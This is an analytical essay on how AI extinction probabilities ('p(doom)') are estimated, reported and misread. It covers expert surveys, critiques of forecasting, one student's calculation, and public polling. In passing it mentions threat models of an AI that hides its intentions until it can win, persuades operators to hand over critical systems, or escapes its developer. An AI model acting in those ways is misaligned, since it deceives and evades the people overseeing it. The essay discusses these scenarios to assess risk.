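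NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports this result directly after Geoffrey Hinton's 10 percent estimate for the death of all humans, and introduces it as less alarming. The article gives the definition, but it reports 18 separate risks as "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm. If the risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would mean an 85 percent chance of at least one. They overlap, so the total would be lower, but the experts' ratings still imply a much higher chance of some catastrophe than the article suggests, though of a much milder kind than Hinton had in mind.

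Even a careful summary can present a majority view as a consensus. In TIME, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the 2023 survey, 70 percent of respondents thought society should prioritize such research more than it does.

Survey organizers can make this kind of mistake themselves. In a Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts predicted what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average prediction was 23 percent, and the Institute's report presented it as the probability of the scenario. A comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that the Institute changed the wording after readers objected. A forecast that 23 percent of a panel will vote for a scenario is different from a 23 percent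 chance that it happens, because a scenario that was certain to get 23 percent of the vote would be certain to lose.

There are now enough published surveys to influence the results of new ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Kauk warns that the models' answers aren't independent judgments and probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Anyone who cites these answers as separate evidence may therefore be counting Grace's respondents twice.

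## Whether a personal probability tells us anything

Surveying thousands of people doesn't help much if each of them is guessing at something nobody can estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think this is true of the risk of human extinction from AI, and they advise policymakers to ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' answers. They worry mainly that a government will use such figures to restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, without being able to give a reason to the people who lose out.

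### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count similar events, calculate from a theory or ask for trust.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. It has to choose which drivers count as similar, but different choices might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. Choosing comparable cases is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence or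 lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes fill the gap. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's farming. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict what AGI will require by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control.

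The remaining reason to accept these probabilities is trust in the people who give them. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand them over, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

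They also doubt that a track record could show who is good at estimating tiny risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, but G never reports less than 1 percent. If the true chance of AI extinction were one in a million, G would overstate it 10,000 times, so it matters which of them a government listens to. If F and G forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing F score better. So many are needed because G's habit affects only one event in a hundred and barely worsens G's score even on those.

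The problem is easier than this suggests. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about a hundred thousand forecasts are enough. An examiner who asks only about rare events needs even fewer. Suppose G gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1 percent were right, there would be about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of at least one happening, so seeing none would be good evidence against G.

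Few forecasters have a record like that, and having one wouldn't show that their p(doom) is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. An excellent record on elections gives us no extra reason to believe someone who predicts that aliens will land within a year.

### After Hubinger's post

Three writers took up parts of this argument in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger's estimate was in the news. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and wrote that nothing backs an expert's figure except the expert's reputation. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) questioned such reputations. Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, noted that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that Jacob Coxon had three years' experience of training research. Epidemiologists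 who argued about COVID could at least compare it with earlier outbreaks.

Gold is right that many people will mistake an Anthropic alignment lead's "10 percent" for an expert measurement. The short careers matter less, because even people with long careers have never seen an AI cause an extinction. Hubinger knows more than most people about how well current alignment methods work, but his percentage combines that knowledge with guesses about politics, timing and much else that he has no special knowledge of.

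Shendruk also points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. But if a prediction had been right, nobody would be alive to read about it, so the record would look the same whether the risk had been large or small. She also objects that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. She cites a public database of more than 1,600 incidents, and recent cases such as a self-driving car that struck a child and a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. Those are good reasons to cover such harms more, but they have no bearing on whether 10 percent is too high.

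Harford raises a different possibility, that even an accurate number might not be much use. He retells a story about planners at a big mainframe maker who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even if their forecast had been perfect, the company would still have made the wrong product. An accurate p(doom) might likewise not show a government which danger to prepare for. Harford asks whether exchanging estimates helps people start a serious conversation about AI or avoid one.

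### Probabilities without an urn

Shendruk's objection that nobody has measured anything would rule out many useful probabilities. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to one-time events, such as Joe Biden winning the 2024 election or people landing on Mars before 2050. The usual objection is that probability belongs to cases like drawing a ball from an urn, where anyone can count the black and white balls. But people have to make plans that depend on elections, where they can't count anything.

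He also maintains, on Astral Codex Ten, that a probability doesn't describe how much information someone has, and doesn't need to. A person might give a 50 percent chance to a fair coin landing heads and a 50 percent chance to one tennis player beating another when she has heard of neither. She should accept the same bets on both. But if she then learns that one of the players is in the world's top ten, she should change her estimate for the match a lot, whereas three heads in a row shouldn't change her estimate for the coin. A p(doom) is like the tennis estimate in that new information could change it a lot, which a single percentage doesn't convey.

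Alexander's defence is a good answer to Shendruk but is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree with him and object only to governments acting on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Gold also accepts that personal probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs.

A stronger reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability by refusing to name one. Suppose a law restricting the most powerful models would cost $100 billion, and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the law, the law is worth its cost when:

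p × 0.5 × $100 trillion > $100 billion

That is true whenever p is above 0.2 percent. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the law to save money is therefore acting as if the risk were below 0.2 percent, whether or not a minister gives a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this kind of calculation and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the possible reward is infinite. If the possible loss is big enough, even a tiny made-up probability will justify drastic measures. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if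 forecasts are so unreliable. He thought policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. It is possible to know that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but that requires a separate argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor left for a later essay.

An informed person's worry can also be evidence, even if the probability she gives is not. If a building inspector moves her family out of a block of flats, the neighbours should take notice, even if her "30 percent chance of collapse" is a guess. How much they learn depends on how often she would move out of a sound building. Hubinger's worry is weaker evidence than the inspector's, because people who fear AI are more likely to go into alignment research, and many of them would be worried even if the true risk were small. Worry from people who joined AI companies for other reasons is more informative. Robins (2026),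 in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to intervene to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a suitable set of past events or a theory from which to derive a p(doom), and mostly right that track records can't show whom to trust. But that doesn't mean the risk is low, since being unable to justify 10 percent is no reason to believe 0.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside the reasons why they might underestimate it, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a sound rule for legislators, but a reader who wants to know how large the risk is needs both sets of reasons.

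### One student's chain of estimates

Some people try to justify a p(doom) by calculating it from smaller estimates. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has done this twice on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same list of claims, getting 2.76 percent in June 2025 and 17.42 percent in August 2026.

The list comes from Liron Shapira, who calls it the "Doom Train". It has eleven claims, each a reason to reject the case for doom, and someone who doesn't expect doom should accept at least one of them. Robins merged two of the claims and gave no number to the last, that worrying about doom is bad reasoning. He gave the rest these probabilities of being true:

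| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| Aligning a superintelligence is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% |
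| Once people solve that problem, they will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% | 1% |

Let A be the chance that AI far beyond human intelligence arrives. Let H be the chance that it arrives and is hostile, meaning that it can do physical harm, its intelligence hasn't made it good, it wants to conquer the universe and attempts to align it fail. A formula that reproduces Robins's results is:

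A = 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94

H = A × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.47

P(doom) = H × 0.70 × 0.99 + (A − H) × 0.20 = 0.42

The first part of the last line is the chance that people fail to stop a hostile AI and it doesn't spare them. The second is the chance that the AI isn't hostile but the future goes badly anyway. The result, 42 percent, is Robins's own-view estimate. In 2025 his figures gave 31 percent.

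Robins thought both results were too high and adjusted them for what other people believe. In 2025 he multiplied his estimate by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters considered the risk tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. The product of these factors is 0.09, so his answer could not have exceeded 9 percent even if he had been certain of doom. Bayes's rule avoids this ceiling by applying such factors to the odds rather than the probability. Before he started, he had believed the answer was between 1 and 5 percent, and he conceded that landing in the middle of that range might look like confirmation bias.

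In 2026 he dropped the first and third factors and replaced the second with a weighted average. He gave 60 percent of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88 percent and the rest to his own 42.22 percent, which gives 17.42 percent. He acknowledges that this change of method explains most of the increase. With the old method, his new beliefs about AI would have raised the result only from 2.76 to 3.8 percent.

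The next table changes one part of the 2026 calculation at a time.

| Change | Own-view estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 17.4% |
| "AI won't try to conquer the universe" goes back to 50% | 34.4% | 14.3% |
| The claim about peace goes from 80% to 60% | 51.5% | 21.1% |
| Superforecasters get 80% of the weight | 42.2% | 9.1% |
| Superforecasters get 60%, but the average uses log-odds | 42.2% | 4.9% |
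| The three factors from 2025 return | 42.2% | 3.8% |

How Robins averages matters more than any of the changes to his beliefs about AI. He calls the 60 percent weight "largely arbitrary" and mentions that he could have used logarithms, which alone would have lowered his headline figure from 17 percent to 5. The claim about peace alone would keep his own-view estimate at 19 percent even if alignment were certain to succeed, and he wrote in 2025 that the claim's 80 percent was "based on nothing but vibes".

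The claims also overlap. Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, told Robins that multiplying them was "fraught with peril" because he hadn't designed them as independent events. For example, an AI whose intelligence had made it good presumably wouldn't try to conquer the universe, so the calculation may count the same reason for hope twice. Counting it once raises the own-view estimate from 42 to 46 percent.

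Robins's revisions illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about counting. In 2025 he compared AI warnings with all the failed prophecies of history. A year later he decided that the right comparison was with leading experts who warn that their own field might cause extinction. He could think of only one other case, nuclear weapons, which is too few to work out a frequency. He also treated insiders' opinions oddly. If their calm in 2025 was evidence of safety, their alarm in 2026 should have been evidence of danger. Instead, he decided he had been naive to defer to them and stopped counting their opinions.

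Multiplying the average probabilities of a chain of steps can give a misleading total, even when the arithmetic is right. Bates warns of this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest essay that puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent. If four steps must all happen, and each has a probability of either 10 or 90 percent with no way to tell which, the average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 6.25 percent. But in 11 of the 16 possible combinations the risk is below 1 percent, and in one it is 66 percent. Someone who has to decide today should still use 6.25 percent, because it accounts for her uncertainty about the steps. Learning more about them will probably lower her estimate, but might raise it enormously.

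The first table is the most useful part of Robins's exercise because it let him and Shapira have an argument on Doom Debates that they could not have had about their totals. They hardly differed on whether AGI was coming, but Robins put the chance that intelligence yields moral goodness at 30 percent and Shapira put it at 2 percent. After they argued about psychopaths for several minutes, Robins said he could plausibly go down to 15 or 20 percent.

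### Smaller disasters that someone can count

Asteroid forecasters learn about big impacts from small ones. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project that Harford describes and Tetlock has joined, tries something similar for AI by having AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. The smallest cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest kill a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the probability of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, human panellists also answered questions about both smaller AI harm events and catastrophe.

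People will be able to check forecasts of smaller disasters and find out which forecasters exaggerate. It is harder to extend those results to extinction, because the estimate depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get deadlier. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least a thousand people have a 10 percent chance of happening in any year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident ten times rarer, one that kills at least 800 million people has a yearly chance of about one in eight million. If each tenfold increase only halves the frequency, the chance is about one in 600.

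Records of small accidents might show which pattern is closer, provided that small and large disasters have the same causes. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids, but the people most worried about AI expect a system that hides its intentions until it can win. Such a system would cause no small disasters first, so a decade without them would be weak evidence against this risk. Forecasts of smaller disasters are a better test for misuse and ordinary accidents.

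### Stories of survival

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reverse the usual question and ask how humanity would survive. They describe four ways. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard or because people ban the research. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that want to. Doom requires all four to fail, so:

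P(doom) = P(science allows it) × P(no ban) × P(bad goals) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability assumes that the earlier protections have failed, which avoids the double counting in Robins's list. But the inputs are still guesses. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these stories. Whether it does depends on what counts as significant. An optimist who gives each protection a 68 percent chance of working gets a total risk of about 1 percent. That confidence doesn't sound unreasonable, though it sounds less modest for the last protection, which has to work in a world that has already built extremely powerful AI with destructive goals.

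The approach also moves the burden of proof onto people who think the risk is small, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. Neither choice is evidence about AI. But the four stories may be more useful to an interviewer than the total, because they lead to different advice. Someone who counts on a ban, as Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI does, will want governments to be ready to act after the first serious accident. Someone who counts on the science being too hard, as Steven Pinker seems to, has little reason to do anything.

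### Evidence and thresholds

Another repair is to ask what would change the estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters in search of events that would shift their views of AI risk, and came away with 75 forecasting questions. An interviewer can use the same method on a small scale. Suppose a researcher's p(doom) is 20 percent. She says it would rise to 40 if an AI system escaped from its developer and stayed free for a month, and she gives that a 30 percent chance of happening by the end of next year. Her estimate if it doesn't happen, q, then has to satisfy:

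0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × q = 0.20

This makes q about 11 percent. If she says a quiet year wouldn't reassure her at all, her numbers conflict, and the interviewer can ask which one she wants to change. A year later, anyone can check whether the event happened and whether she changed her probability.

The same news can give someone reasons both to raise and to lower their estimate. Robins thought that recent incidents of AI systems breaking rules made it less likely that intelligence leads to goodness, but the response to them made him more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous system in time. Some people may also have no honest answer to give. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI risk to examine their differences. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up to the 2022 tournament traced many disagreements to worldviews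 that go well beyond AI. A single event in the next year is unlikely to change those worldviews.

An interviewer can also ask at what probability someone would act differently. Yoshua Bengio's answer would be 0.1 percent or lower. For the head of an AI company, the relevant figure is how much the risk would fall if the company stopped. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used an asteroid to show how this differs from the overall risk. If space agencies were sure to deflect the asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission.

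### Questions to ask instead

An interviewer who wants to replace "What's your p(doom)?" has several options, all of which take longer.

Asking a guest "What do you expect to prevent a catastrophe?" brings out their survival story and gives the next guest something specific to dispute. The question also assumes there is a catastrophe to prevent, so a sceptic may reasonably object to it. The answers can't be listed as numbers, and the interviewer needs to know enough about bans, alignment and oversight to notice a vague answer.

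An interviewer could ask, "What could happen by the end of next year that would make you much more or much less worried?" The guest then has to name something others can check. But the answer is of little use unless somebody follows up later, and few programmes invite a guest back just to find out whether she changed her mind. A cautious guest can also pick an event that almost certainly won't happen.

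A question such as "How likely is an AI accident that kills a thousand people before 2030?" would let listeners check forecasts against events within a few years. The interviewer would first have to define "AI accident", which is tedious on air. Listeners would also learn little about extinction, the subject most of them came for.

For executives, the most useful question may be "How high would the risk have to be for you to stop, and how do you know it isn't that high already?" Without the second half, an executive could name a high threshold and then decline to estimate the risk. The question suits only the few people who could stop something, and they have the most to lose by answering. An interviewer who insists on an answer may not get another interview.

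## What readers take from the number

Axios reported that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but that people outside were increasingly hearing it "as a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment". Axios was trying to explain the uproar over Evan Hubinger's figure and Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which had by then drawn more than 110 million views on X.

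That may describe how researchers talk among themselves, but it is a poor description of Hubinger's post. The post was a sincere warning, and the public understood it as one, but the percentage couldn't show them how firmly he held that estimate.

Hubinger's support made Coxon's warning "vastly more explosive", according to Axios. Many people took the post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) described a public left "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", which she presented as her own impression as a reporter. She also complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do.

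### Boarding the plane

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. The comparison is right about how much risk people tolerate. Almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk of dying from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, even though 10 percent looks small on a scale that runs to 100.

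The Boeing comparison is less good at explaining where the number comes from, because people are used to hearing about air safety in terms of measured rates, and Hubinger's 10 percent is a belief. Even so, most passengers would get off an untested plane if its chief engineer guessed that it had a one-in-ten chance of crashing. But a second opinion, which the Boeing comparison leaves out, matters more when there is no measured rate. A passenger who has seen the crash records learns little from asking another engineer. If the plane is untested and a second engineer says one in 1,000, the passenger should be much less frightened, though perhaps still unwilling to fly.

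An airline passenger can avoid the risk by missing the trip, but no individual can opt out of the risks of AI development, and stopping it might mean giving up large benefits. Someone with a fatal illness may reasonably accept an operation that kills one patient in ten. Whether AI is more like the flight or the operation depends on what people expect to gain from it, although the patient, unlike most of humanity, can choose whether to accept the risk.

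When TechRadar covered Amodei's 25 percent, it asked readers to imagine a one-in-four chance of their car exploding every time they turned the key. Amodei had given a single figure for how the whole development of AI turns out, but the analogy repeats the risk with each start. After ten starts, a work week of commuting, the chance of at least one explosion would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent.

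### A 30 percent chance of rain

Weather forecasts are where most people regularly see probabilities, and many misread them. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York in the autumn of 2002 about what such a forecast means. It offered three interpretations: rain in 30 percent of the region, for 30 percent of the time, or on 30 percent of days like tomorrow.

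Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the respondents in each European city did. The most popular choice in all four European cities was "30 percent of the time", and people there picked the correct answer as the least appropriate more often than either of the others. Americans misread forecasts too. The psychologist Susan Joslyn reports in *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (University of Washington, 2009) that many people think a 20 percent chance of rain refers to a share of the area or of the day.

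Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast more than the public. A probability for a single event doesn't specify which class of events it refers to, so people supply one. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. Many thought he meant that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, and when he began putting it that way, patients seemed less anxious.

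Readers could easily make similar mistakes about p(doom). Several people in New York and Berlin thought the rain forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A reader could likewise take "10 percent" to mean that one AI researcher in ten expects extinction, especially since surveys do report shares of researchers. Someone who thinks a rain forecast gives the share of the region that will get rain might take a 10 percent p(doom) to mean that a tenth of humanity will die. The word "doom" allows that reading, though the phrase "kill all humans" rules it out.

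A meteorologist can clear up the confusion by talking about days like tomorrow, but this remedy works less well for p(doom) because nobody has a set of Earths like this one to talk about. The nearest equivalent came from a young woman in Athens, who said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of many possible Earths, some of which fail. Imagining many Earths explains what a p(doom) means, but it doesn't give anyone a way to check the number.

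Misreading the rain forecast also did little harm. The researchers asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand, and the average answer was between 51 and 56 percent whichever interpretation of the forecast people had chosen. People have had years to learn from experience what to do about a 30 percent chance of rain.

### An 87 percent chance of winning

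Elections are a closer comparison, since each happens only once. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared the respondent's views. Some saw that candidate's expected vote share, some saw the probability of winning, and some saw both. In this race, 55 percent of the vote corresponded to an 87 percent chance of winning, so the groups got much the same information in different forms.

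People who read that the candidate would get 55 percent of the vote expected 56.5 percent. People who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning expected 64.6 percent of the vote, a landslide, and were more certain about who would win. About 9 percent of those who saw only the probability gave that number, to within a point, as the candidate's expected share of the vote.

When respondents were asked how likely the candidate was to win, however, those who had just read "87 percent" gave an average answer of 70. In every group, answers moved strongly towards 50. An answer of 70 is a little over half of the way from 50 to 87. If readers moved a p(doom) towards 50 by the same proportion, Hubinger's 10 percent would become nearly 30, and catastrophe would seem much more likely to them than he had estimated.

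That figure is only an illustration, and there are reasons to doubt it. Part of the shift came from people confusing the chance of winning with the share of the vote, which is usually near 50% in a close race, and p(doom) has no vote share to confuse it with. Voters also have good reasons to distrust a confident election forecast, particularly after 2016. But the study does show that a reader's estimate can differ by 17 points from the probability they read in an article a moment earlier.

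Westwood and colleagues then tested whether forecasts change what people do. In a game with 1,171 other participants, each player belonged to one of two teams, could pay $1 to vote, and won $2 if their team won or lost $2 if it lost. Moving a team's chances of winning 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by about 3 percentage points, and a 40-point move reduced it by about 7. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect. People seem to have voted less when they thought the result was settled.

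By analogy, Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999 percent and Yann LeCun's "less than 0.01" might both discourage people from acting, while 10 or 50 percent might encourage them. As with AI risk, the choices of the players in the game affected the outcome. But the players knew exactly what they could do and what it cost, and they learned the result after each of five rounds. A reader of Hubinger's post has no vote to cast, which was roughly Forlini's complaint.

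Even election forecasters have few past results to be judged on. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to establish that a forecaster is good at predicting them. But unlike people who estimate the chance of AI catastrophe, election forecasters have polls to work from and learn the result in November.

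### Ranges and trust

A speaker who, like Demis Hassabis, worries about implying too much precision could give a range but might fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

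In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a minimum and maximum, and some saw it with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.5 for the single figure, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The range did not significantly change trust in the report's writers, but the sentence lowered it slightly. On the BBC site, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent alone, with the word "estimated", or with that word and a range of 3.7 to 4.1. The range made the figure seem a little less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

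A smaller finding is that adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people see a number as more uncertain. Fortune's "personally estimates" may therefore tell readers less than a careful editor would hope, though "personally" could signal some uncertainty. People's sense of how uncertain a number was also barely changed when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of its range. Jan Leike's 10 to 90 percent might thus strike readers as only a little vaguer than Amodei's 10 to 25. Readers would have a better chance of noticing that difference than the people in the experiment did, because most people know that a probability runs from 0 to 100 percent, while few know what range is normal for an unemployment figure.

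The experiments concerned present facts that a statistical office had measured. A p(doom) is a guess about the future that already expresses uncertainty, so a range around it expresses uncertainty about the probability itself. Evidence on forecasts is less encouraging. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. Reactions also vary. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* covers earlier research on environmental risks in which 25 to 49 percent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

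Hassabis could probably give a range without losing most people's trust, but that is an inference from experiments with unemployment figures. The same experiments suggest that a vague verbal hedge reduces trust more than a range does. "Non-zero" may have the same effect, although the experiments didn't test that phrase.

### What pollsters asked in the autumn of 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival in the weeks after Coxon resigned. None of the polls described here asked for a percentage.

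Politico's poll asked people to choose among levels of risk described in words. The firm Public First ran it online with 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added these up and reported that 63 percent "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That is accurate, but "could" makes it a weak claim.

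Describing the risk in words instead of percentages did not prevent errors when other outlets repeated the results. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, reported that 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's called the risk moderate. In The Blaze's breakdown, only 29 and 27 percent did. The three risk levels add up to 72 and 61 percent, so Cumhuriyet almost certainly mistook the totals for the middle answer. Cumhuriyet also reported that about half of respondents believed AI executives were sincere in their warnings, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing.

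In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But more of them worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33 percent). In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. In the AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), whose main question did not mention extinction, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast.

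These answers can't be compared with the AI Impacts medians, because someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent might tick "moderate" or "significant". Concern also differs from estimated risk, since a person can be very concerned about a small risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* warned that majority opinion is not a good guide to reality on this question, and treated Politico's result as a sign of how much Americans dislike AI.

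It is also hard to find any effect of Hubinger's number in the polls. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey in which 53 percent of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, but that survey was from October 2025, eleven months before Hubinger's post. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March, though that question could have missed a change in views about extinction. To detect such a change, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about human survival shortly before and after 8 September.

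In the 2025 survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles asks how believing that extinction is possible might affect people who carry on as before. They are not necessarily inconsistent, because giving up a chatbot would barely reduce the risk. But ticking "somewhat likely" commits respondents to nothing, and few of them are likely to have considered whether they would bet on it.

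### An evening at Harvard

One study did ask members of the public for a probability, before and after they heard the arguments. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both times.

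In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean answer rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, because 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Twenty-nine raised it and six lowered it. The paper reports that the median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, which makes the change sound like 20 points.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it, which is too few to mean much. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's, which is a little worrying because they had spent an hour on a question that divides people who have studied it for decades.

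The study relied on a self-selected audience and had no comparison group that heard a different speaker or none. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves, and acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The results show that an hour of argument can change the views of an interested audience, mostly those new to the subject. They don't show how a bare figure in a headline would affect readers, because this audience heard the reasons.

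### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics have long said that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Amanda Shendruk raised partly the same objection to p(doom) in September 2026.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about either AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone was the same across groups.

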